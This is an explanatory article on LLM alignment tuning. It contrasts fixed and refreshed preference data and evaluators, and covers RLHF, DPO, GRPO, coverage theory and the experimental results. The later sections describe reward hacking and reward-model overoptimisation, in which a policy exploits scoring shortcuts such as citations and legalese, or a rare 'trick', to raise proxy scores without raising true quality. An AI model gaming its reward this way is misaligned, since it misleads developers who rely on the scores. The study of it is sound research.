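# Open-loop and closed-loop alignment data: when preference data and evaluators must change with the model

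## How preference data is produced, and what makes the process open-loop or closed-loop

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it has no settled tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Alignment tuning is the later stage of training that tries to instil these tendencies. Developers usually have the model write several responses to the same prompt, ask a person or another model which response is better, and then adjust the model to make responses like the better one more likely. The prompts, responses and judgements are called preference data.

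Every response in a preference dataset came from a particular model at a particular moment, and training then changes what the model writes. An open-loop pipeline keeps the responses, the judge or both fixed during training. A closed-loop pipeline uses the model's current outputs to update the responses, the judge or both. These updates cost money because they require new text and new judgements, so it matters what they achieve and which part of the pipeline needs them most.

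### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and detailed account of the whole process, as used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. One of its sample prompts is a request for a short story in which a bear visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. By this stage, contractors have written example answers to other prompts and the developers have trained the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning), so the policy can write a passable bear story. It writes between four and nine stories, and a contractor ranks them. The ranking gives a comparison for every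 pair of stories, so four stories give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. These judgements are noisy, since the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

No team of forty contractors can read everything the policy writes during training. The OpenAI team therefore trained a second network, a reward model, on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the contractors' choices:

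$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the judge prefers the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring story a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every bear story would not change any prediction.

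The last step updates the policy. The usual goal is a high score with a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$P$ is the distribution of prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the responses varied and keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The objective therefore already accounts for the evaluator being accurate only over a limited range of responses.

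It also has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two bear stories and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The optimal policy writes the higher-scoring story 2.7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. If that one-point difference is an error, the policy amplifies it by the same factor.

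Algorithms differ in how they pursue this objective, and also in whether they need fresh responses to do it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples a response from the policy, scores it with the reward model, and compares the score with one predicted by another network, the value model. It then makes the response more probable if the score was higher than predicted, and less probable if it was lower. PPO also clips the update to limit how far a single batch can move the policy.

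Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does not use a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above so that $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ serves as the reward, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Training then needs only pairs of winning and losing responses, and the policy does not have to generate any text.

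*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's project on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO drops PPO's value model and has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. The credit for each response is its score minus the group's average, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation.

### Responses and evaluator, taken separately

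Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how such data comes about, offers a compact notation for the dataset behind all of these methods:

$$D = \{(x, \mathbf{y}, s) \;\mid\; x \sim P,\;\; \mathbf{y} \sim S(\cdot \mid x),\;\; s \sim E(\cdot \mid x, \mathbf{y})\}$$

Prompts come from $P$, candidate responses come from a sampler $S$, and judgements come from an evaluator $E$, which may be a person, a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a judge working through a list of criteria. The formula does not include time. To add it, let $\pi_t$ be the policy after $t$ updates. We can then ask whether $S$ and $E$ depend on $\pi_t$.

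For the sampler, this depends on which model wrote the responses. Responses are on-policy if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy if another model or an earlier version of the policy did. A frozen reward model produces new scores throughout training because it keeps receiving new stories, but it is still fixed if the same story would get the same score on the first day and the last. The evaluator $E$ depends on the policy only when the policy's outputs lead to a change in how $E$ judges.

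| Responses ($S$) | Evaluator ($E$) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Offline DPO on a finished set of labelled pairs |
| Fresh from the policy | Fixed | Standard RLHF: PPO or GRPO against a frozen reward model |
| Fresh from the policy | Renewed | Iterated RLHF: new responses, new judgements, retrained reward model |
| Fixed | Renewed | Stored behaviour, scored again whenever the reward model changes |

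The data used in offline DPO can be further from the policy than the basic recipe suggests. In that recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people label them, and the policy is trained on the results. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from an unavailable model. They propose first training a stand-in reference model on the winning responses, which reduces the mismatch at the start. The method does not address the mismatch that develops as training changes the policy.

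Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is half closed because the reward model scores the policy's newest stories at every step but was trained on older ones. The same is true of GRPO with a frozen reward model. The description fits less well where $E$ is a program that compares a final answer in mathematics with a known solution. Such a checker is also fixed, but it was not fitted to a particular model's writing, so its accuracy suffers less when the writing changes.

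Iterated RLHF renews both parts, at very different speeds. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the judging and training steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO. InstructGPT was therefore closer to the half-closed case than its description as a repeatable cycle implies. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% of older data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a much tighter cycle, in which a simulated judge chooses between responses, the reward model takes one update from those choices, and the policy takes its next step using the updated reward model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports using a similar idea to train its large production model, Kimi K2, where a stream of fresh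 responses to tasks with checkable answers keeps the model's internal critic accurate on the latest policy.

Responses can also stay fixed while the evaluator changes, as in a close example from traffic control. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains a signal controller on a store of past actions and their outcomes, with a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences. Each time the reward model changes, the system rescores everything in the store, so that old and new records carry rewards from the same source. The example isn't a pure case because the store also keeps growing. A language-model version would keep an archive of old responses and rescore them with an updated judge. This would avoid generating new text, but the archive would contain no examples of what the policy has only recently learned to write.

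Much of practice lies between the table's "fixed" and "fresh" data. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes a typical contract for human judgements in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Lambert adds that buyers of such data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the current family of models and not necessarily from the latest update. This kind of loop is closed, but with a delay of weeks, during which the policy may go through many updates that no judge has evaluated.

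The reference model in the KL penalty can also be fixed or updated during training. Iterative GRPO resets it to the current policy at the start of each round. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) reports the same practice in Kimi K2 and its predecessor K1.5, and relies on it to prove that the method reaches a near-optimal policy. A reset leaves $S$ and $E$ unchanged but changes which model the penalty keeps the policy close to. With a fixed reference, that is the model whose responses the reward model probably learned from. After a reset, it is only the last round's policy, so the total distance from the original model can keep growing. Resetting the reference while the reward model stays frozen therefore removes one of the safeguards that made freezing tolerable.

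### What the control-theory vocabulary does and does not carry over

In control engineering, an open-loop controller acts without measuring the result. A toaster on a timer works this way, so it can burn thin bread. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, measures the result and adjusts its action to correct any error.

By that definition, standard RLHF is already closed-loop. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training uses the scores to update the policy's weights. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), who describe generative models in the language of control engineering in *Controllable AI*, count weight updates as the slowest kind of feedback in their scheme. In standard RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. This is like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer, which is still a closed-loop device but holds the room at the wrong temperature.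 So when alignment researchers call a pipeline with a frozen reward model open-loop, they are stretching the term to cover feedback from a reward model that nobody checks.

System identification, a neighbouring branch of the same discipline, fits better. Engineers in this field build a mathematical model of a machine from recordings of its behaviour. They can record the machine running without feedback (open-loop identification) or under the controller that will eventually run it (closed-loop identification). Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a basic result that a model fitted to open-loop recordings can look accurate on those recordings but be arbitrarily bad in the conditions the controller creates. They apply this result to supervised training, where a language model learns to continue text that people wrote but in use has to continue its own. A reward model is a close parallel because it too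 learns from data recorded before the policy began to respond to it.

Alignment research has borrowed the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" from control theory, but not the theorems. Amo Alonso and Pavone say that, as far as they know, applying the formal methods of closed-loop identification to text generation is still an entirely open problem. A closed-loop process is also not necessarily stable, since many feedback controllers oscillate or diverge.

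Machine learning papers also use the terms in different ways. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls an evaluation open-loop if it stops once there is a score, with no check on whether the score is trustworthy and no guarantee that it changes the system under test. Standard RLHF would count as closed-loop on the second criterion, because its scores are used to change the policy. A robotics paper, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), uses "closed-loop" for a reward model that its developers periodically update on the robot's newest attempts. This is the sense that matters for preference data.

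### Song's contrast, and three things "recalibration" can mean

Song lists open-loop versus closed-loop alignment among the basic trade-offs in designing these pipelines. Song argues that many pipelines operate as if in an open loop, "treating preference data and evaluators as static", even though the policy's changing outputs keep reshaping the data. Song expects two problems. First, some training losses concentrate the policy on a few kinds of response, so diversity falls and the evaluator has less to compare in the next round of sampling. Second, the policy will exploit any shortcut it finds in the scoring, raising its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking. The survey says that pipelines therefore need response resampling and evaluator recalibration.

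The survey tests neither, and Song says in the limitations section that it evaluates no algorithm empirically and does not rank methods by experiment. Song also does not say how often to resample or how to tell when an evaluator needs attention. The comparison table sorts some forty methods by whether their responses are offline or online, but has no column for whether the evaluator ever changes, so PPO against a frozen reward model appears as "online". The practical advice is also milder than the diagnosis, since Song considers offline alignment often sufficient and cheap where a large, good preference dataset already exists. The survey is a useful statement of the problem but provides no evidence about how to solve it.

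"Recalibration" is the vaguer of the two remedies, because at least three quite different operations go by that name or could.

The mildest is rescaling the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, so this shift only makes training more convenient. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$, which is to push the policy harder in the direction it was already going. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does react to the current policy, since each new group has its own average and spread. If the reward model scores the wrong bear story higher, it will still do so after any uniform rescaling.

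Retraining the evaluator can reverse that preference. It requires new judgements on new responses, which can come from contractors, a stronger model or, in mathematics, checking answers against known solutions. Of these operations, only retraining changes the reward model's weights, so only retraining can teach the reward model about a kind of response that was missing from its earlier training data.

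When the evaluator is a judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria to check one by one), developers can instead rewrite the criteria. *AMARIS* (2026) automates this by having a language model read individual responses from the training run, look for symptoms such as keyword stuffing or padding, and decide whether the rubric needs a "patch" or an "upgrade". A patch repairs an error or closes a loophole, in order to measure the same quality more accurately. An upgrade raises the standard, so the same bear story may earn full marks early in training and fewer later, and the reward curve may stay flat while the policy is still improving.

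## Why old comparisons tell less about a model that has changed

A stored comparison can become less useful even if the criteria behind it stay the same. Suppose a contractor correctly judged one bear story to be better than another. That judgement stays correct throughout training, but once the policy has stopped writing stories like either of them, the comparison is little help in choosing between the stories it writes now.

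A pair can also stop mattering because the policy has already learned it. DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. This weight falls from 0.5 at $m=0$ to less than 0.02 at $m=4$. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) tracks this effect by ranking a fixed set of 4,134 pairs at training steps 50, 150 and 250, using a gradient-based score of usefulness. The rank correlation between early and late checkpoints fell below 0.5, where 1 would mean an unchanged order. A developer who picks the most useful pairs before training may therefore find that others are more useful later.

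### Density ratios and effective sample size

The density ratio measures how much more often the current policy gives a response than the model that supplied the data:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Statisticians use this ratio as an importance weight. To estimate an average over the current policy's responses from old ones, they multiply each old response's value by its weight. The estimate is right on average, but a few responses can carry nearly all the weight.

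Take 20,000 labelled stories, of which 0.1%, or about 20, end with a moral addressed to the reader. Training then raises this habit to 30% of the policy's output and changes nothing else. Each of the 20 stories now has a weight of $0.30/0.001 = 300$, and each of the others has a weight of $0.70/0.999 \approx 0.70$. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{20{,}000^2}{20 \times 300^2 + 19{,}980 \times 0.70^2} \approx 221$$

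The 20,000 old stories are about as useful as 221 new ones for estimating an average over what the policy writes now, even though every label is still correct.

Even 221 is an overestimate, because preference data consists of pairs. The 20,000 stories make 10,000 pairs, and about 20 of those compare a story that has a moral with one that doesn't. There is only about a 1% chance that even one of the 10,000 pairs contains two stories with morals. If the pairs were drawn from the current policy, 9% of them would. The old data therefore holds a little evidence on whether stories should have morals and almost none on what makes one moral better than another. Some methods reweight DPO's pairs or the reward model's training data, which can put more emphasis on the 20 stories with morals but can't add new ones.

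Coverage is how well a dataset represents the responses a policy gives. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the average density ratio over the policy's own responses, which is 90.5 in the example. Dividing 20,000 by 90.5 gives 221 again, because the average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, a distance between distributions that depends on the squared density ratio. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) calls the link between this divergence and effective sample size well known.

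The same quantity limits how badly a reward model can do on new responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider rewards between 0 and 1 and prove that the average error on the current policy's responses is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2} \times \text{(root-mean-square error on the training data)}$$

The first factor is 9.5 in the example. Suppose the reward model overrates every story with a moral by 0.6 and scores all other stories perfectly. Its root-mean-square error on the old data is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.019$, which looks excellent. On the current output, its average error is $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, almost the largest error the bound allows.

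Effective sample size can also miss the problem. If only 0.001% of the original model's stories had morals, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 20,000 sampled stories had one. All the weights would then be equal, and the formula would return the full 20,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a standard check based on estimated variance has a similar flaw. For a given tolerance, the estimate will probably pass the check by some fixed sample size, however far apart the two distributions are.

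### How a better sampler produces better data

Density ratios treat every response as unrelated to the others. A model generalises, so 20 morals about bears can also teach it about morals in stories about whales. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of coverage that accounts for this, and analyses a simple on-policy version of DPO. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, an oracle picks the better one, and a DPO update on the new batch produces the next policy. The reference model stays fixed.

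The analysis describes each response by a list of numerical features. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of those features over a policy's responses, $\pi_0$ the original policy, and $\pi^*$ the ideal policy, meaning the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi_0)$$

In other words, along any direction in feature space, the variance of the ideal policy's responses is at most $C$ times that of the original policy's. This matters because a comparison is informative about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. If the only feature is whether a story has a moral, and the ideal rate is 30%, the variance under the ideal policy is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The variance in the old data is about 0.001, so $C$ is about 210. $C$ never exceeds the largest density ratio, which is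 300 here, and it may be far smaller with good features. The theorems use the largest value of $C$ among all policies within a distance $R$ of the ideal one.

Kim and colleagues prove that a learner limited to $n$ comparisons sampled from the original policy has, in the hardest cases, an error of at least order $\sqrt{C/n}$, whatever algorithm it uses. The error is the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones. At this rate, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and getting within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$.

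On-policy training does better because $C$ changes along the way. If $r_k$ is the distance from the ideal policy after $k$ rounds, and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage among policies within distance $r$, then up to constants and logarithms

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

with $n$ comparisons in each round. The first batch comes from the original policy and pays the full price, so it needs about $C$ comparisons before the update can be relied on to bring the policy closer. A closer policy has better coverage, and the next batch of the same size leaves a smaller error. Say the first update raises morals from 0.1% to 3% of stories. The next 20,000 stories then contain about 600 morals where the first batch had 20, and $C$ drops from 210 to about 7.

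The guaranteed error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order $R/\sqrt{n}$, which does not depend on $C$. To get within $\varepsilon$, the on-policy learner needs a total of roughly $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C \log(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, whichever is larger. In the offline learner's total, $C$ is multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of a logarithm. A further result suggests using more of the comparisons in early batches, when coverage is poor, and in a large final batch for precision.

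The first batch is still necessary. If it contains no morals, nobody judges one, and the next policy has no particular reason to write more of them. On-policy sampling improves the data on things the policy already does occasionally, but it is a poor way to discover things the policy never does. Kim and colleagues construct a sampler that avoids the dependence on $C$. It draws half of each batch from a distribution worked out before training and chosen to vary every feature, and it converges in two rounds. So data collected in advance can be very useful if someone designs it for coverage. But this design requires a separate optimisation over possible responses for every prompt, which is hard to imagine for open-ended writing.

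The proofs make the strong assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy is a softmax over a linear function of fixed features. A real language model's features change as it trains. The proofs also assume that a policy of this form can represent the ideal policy. The oracle's labels may be noisy, but they must follow the true preferences, because otherwise the policy converges to whatever the oracle prefers. The theory therefore isolates the benefit of fresh responses by assuming that the evaluator has no systematic errors.

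The experiments relax that last assumption, since frozen reward models supply the labels. One trains a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Over five runs, on-policy DPO improved markedly across five rounds. Offline DPO, which made five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. The other trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat and tests it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

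| Policy | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% |

After three rounds, the on-policy model leads by 4.2 points on the adjusted measure and 2.4 on the raw one. It was still slightly behind on the raw measure after two rounds. Offline DPO stayed ahead on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by 57.2 to 55.5. The on-policy gains are respectable, but the comparison is confounded because the on-policy model had more data as well as newer data. Five rounds produce five different batches of labelled pairs, while five passes reuse one batch. A fairer control would draw all five batches from the original model. The experiments report win rates and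 reward scores but not coverage, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't test the rates it predicts.

### Why DPO is not exempt

Offline DPO trains no separate reward model, but its policy also serves as an implicit one, which can go out of date because training fits its scores only to the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference model writes two bear stories with probability 50% each, and people like them equally. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the two stories' probabilities under the policy. A policy that writes each story 5% of the time therefore has the same loss as the reference model, and the other 90% of its output can be stories nobody has compared.

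Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the problem remains even if the implicit scores on the known stories are almost right. With $\beta = 0.1$, scores that are too low by 0.01 leave nearly 10% of the probability for other stories. They prove that DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, a limit on the density ratio for every policy that training might produce. RLHF with bounded reward scores needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, where unfamiliar stories would appear, while DPO applies the penalty only through the stored responses.

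In the counterexample, the reference model gives some responses zero probability. Real language models give every string a nonzero probability, so in practice the divergence is large but finite. On TL;DR, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, Song and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 44.9 after offline DPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69.0 on a 2.8-billion-parameter one. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that importance weighting needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples when the log density ratio stays close to its average. By that rule, it would take more than $10^{19}$ reweighted responses from the reference to represent the smaller model's output. Song and colleagues then added a KL penalty measured on fresh responses, which required no new judgements. The smaller model's divergence fell to 27.1 and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. The larger model's divergence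 fell to 49.0 and its win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, across three model sizes and seven values of $\beta$. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its reference, though IPO on the largest model showed little or no decline. With loose KL constraints, the best result often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at picking the winner in preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of what the policy wrote, so a developer could not have used that accuracy to detect the decline.

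Data from a different model adds a mismatch before training begins. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports slow convergence and unstable gradients when DPO used preference data gathered for another family of models. Fine-tuning on the winning responses first, as DPO's inventors proposed, made the updates more stable. The paper suggests that, without this step, the model may have to adjust to differences in formatting before it can learn from the preferences.

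### What a KL penalty limits

The reward model in the earlier example overrates morals by 0.6. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$, that error multiplies the odds of a moral by $e^{6} \approx 403$ and raises the share of stories with one from 0.1% to 29%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share would rise to only 2%. A stronger penalty can therefore limit an error like this one, but it limits a real improvement of the same size just as much.

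A KL penalty also protects coverage only weakly. Moving morals from 0.1% to 30% cuts the effective sample size by a factor of 90, yet it produces a KL divergence of only about 1.5, far below the values measured on TL;DR. The divergence stays small because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the logarithm of 300 is 5.7. Huang and colleagues show that when rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can have density ratios of order $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. Adding a chi-squared penalty limits the ratios to order $1+R_{\max}/\beta$. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are about 22,000 and 11. Their modified DPO uses this stronger penalty and is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data covers well, but the guarantee doesn't extend to good responses that the data barely contains.

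Tang and colleagues add that the KL penalty is the same whether the objective uses the true or the learned reward, so it cancels when one objective is subtracted from the other. The penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and helps only by limiting how often the policy produces responses that trigger them. It also compares the policy with its reference on each prompt separately. If the comparisons were all about stories and users start asking for legal advice, the policy can stay close to its reference on every prompt and still be far from the comparison data.

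How far the policy should move depends on how much data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify adding only about 2.3 to the budget. Their derivation treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, which rules out generalisation between responses. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true preferences, and all the responses came from one fixed model. The theorem also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which responses are good. That holds for an open-loop dataset but fails from the second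 on-policy round onwards, because earlier judgements have shaped the policy that writes the responses.

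## Why a fixed evaluator misjudges a model trained against it

The theory of on-policy training in the last section assumed that whoever compares the responses makes no systematic errors. A frozen reward model does make such errors, and training makes them more harmful in two ways. One is distribution shift, in which the policy begins to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The other is selection, in which training favours the highest-scoring responses, including a disproportionate number that the reward model overrates. The two usually occur together, but either can cause harm alone, and fresh data helps more with distribution shift than with selection.

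### Distribution shift: the best fit to old stories may not fit new ones

Suppose the true quality of a bear story depends only on its length $L$, in hundreds of words, and equals $10L - L^2$. Quality rises up to 500 words and then falls. The original policy writes stories of 200, 300 and 400 words, with quality scores of 16, 21 and 24. The reward model can only represent a straight line, and to keep the arithmetic easy, it learns from these scores directly instead of from comparisons. The best-fitting line rises by 4 points per hundred words and ranks every pair of these stories correctly.

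Training against that line makes the stories longer. The new stories, at 600, 700 and 800 words, are worth 24, 21 and 16, so the line, which scores longer stories higher, ranks every pair in the wrong order. The best-fitting line for the new stories falls by 4 points per hundred words. Adding a million more of the old stories would not help, because they would only confirm the upward slope.

A reward model with a squared term could have recovered the whole curve from the old stories, so the example depends on limited capacity. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take this to be the normal case, since a reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with weights $\theta$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$.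 Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that minimise this loss on unlimited pairs from the original policy, and $\theta_t$ the weights that minimise it on pairs from the current policy $\pi_t$. Then, by definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta_0) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta_t)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only before the first update. In a toy experiment, Ackermann and colleagues gave a reward model four hidden units and a bumpy true reward to learn. Its accuracy at ranking pairs from the current policy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then got worse. (Their remedy reweights the old comparisons and needs no new judgements.)

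The inequality gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which could be negligible for a large reward model. Test results suggest that it often isn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models do worse when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes, especially models that output only a score. A change in the questions also compounds the effect of a change in the responses. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage factor in their error bound is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. If the response factor is 9.5, as in the example of stories with morals, a prompt factor of 2 allows the coverage factor to reach 19.

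### Selection: searching for high scores finds the errors

Now suppose the policy never changes. It writes 16 bear stories, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. Each score is the story's true quality plus an independent error. True quality and error each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The winning story scores 2.50 on average but is worth only 1.25. The evaluator has no bias over the 16 stories as a group. But a story can win by being good or by being overrated, and the typical winner is some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and errors. If $X$ is the true quality, $Z$ the error and $\hat{x}$ the observed score, and both averages are 0, then

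$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When true quality and the evaluator's error have equal variances, half of any score reflects true quality on average. Such errors waste effort, but a more thorough search never does worse than a less thorough one, because true quality keeps rising with the score.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one story in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its quality is one standard deviation below average. Such a story gets the highest score whenever it appears. The chance that at least one appears is 1.6% among 16 stories, 9.5% among 100 and 63% among 1,000.

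| Stories sampled | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, ordinary errors only | Winner's true quality, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.21 |

The last column rises and then collapses, even though the evaluator is wrong about the trick only once in 1,000 stories and would score very well on a test set.

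Reinforcement learning combines the two causes. It selects the trick and then makes it common, so the policy ends up writing mostly the kind of story that was rarest in the reward model's training data. Retraining the reward model on those stories can correct how it scores this trick, but the new reward model will have other errors, and further training will select for those.

### The proxy-gold gap, and how to track it

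Researchers measure the damage with two evaluators. The proxy $\hat{r}$ supplies the training reward, while the gold evaluator $r$ is a stronger one that training never uses. If both average zero on the original policy's responses, the proxy-gold gap after $t$ updates is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\hat{r}(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r(x,y)]$$

For ordinary errors in the table, the gap grows from 1.25 with 16 stories to 2.29 with 1,000. The centring is necessary because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The two evaluators' scores must also be in comparable units, or the gap will partly reflect the choice of scale.

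A developer can track the gap by saving the policy at regular intervals, sampling responses to the same held-out prompts each time, and scoring them with both evaluators. The developer has to plot the gold score as well as the gap, because with ordinary errors the gap widens even as true quality rises.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from legal reasoning, where the proxy rewards surface features such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The rolling correlation between them stayed near zero and was often negative, so the policy was learning essentially only the surface features.

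Correlation can also warn of trouble before the next update. Suppose a small training step raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to how far its proxy score is from the average. The expected gold score then changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores under the current policy:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\hat{r}, r)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. In the example about length, this covariance is positive for the old stories and negative for the new ones, so true quality must peak somewhere in between. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar simplification to ask how robust a proxy is without running the training. Its proxies imitate a stronger expert model. A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 steps in every iteration,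 and it was much less robust than one that also learned from the expert's written feedback. Better proxies generally agreed more with the expert, and their agreement was more robust.

### The 2022 curves and later findings

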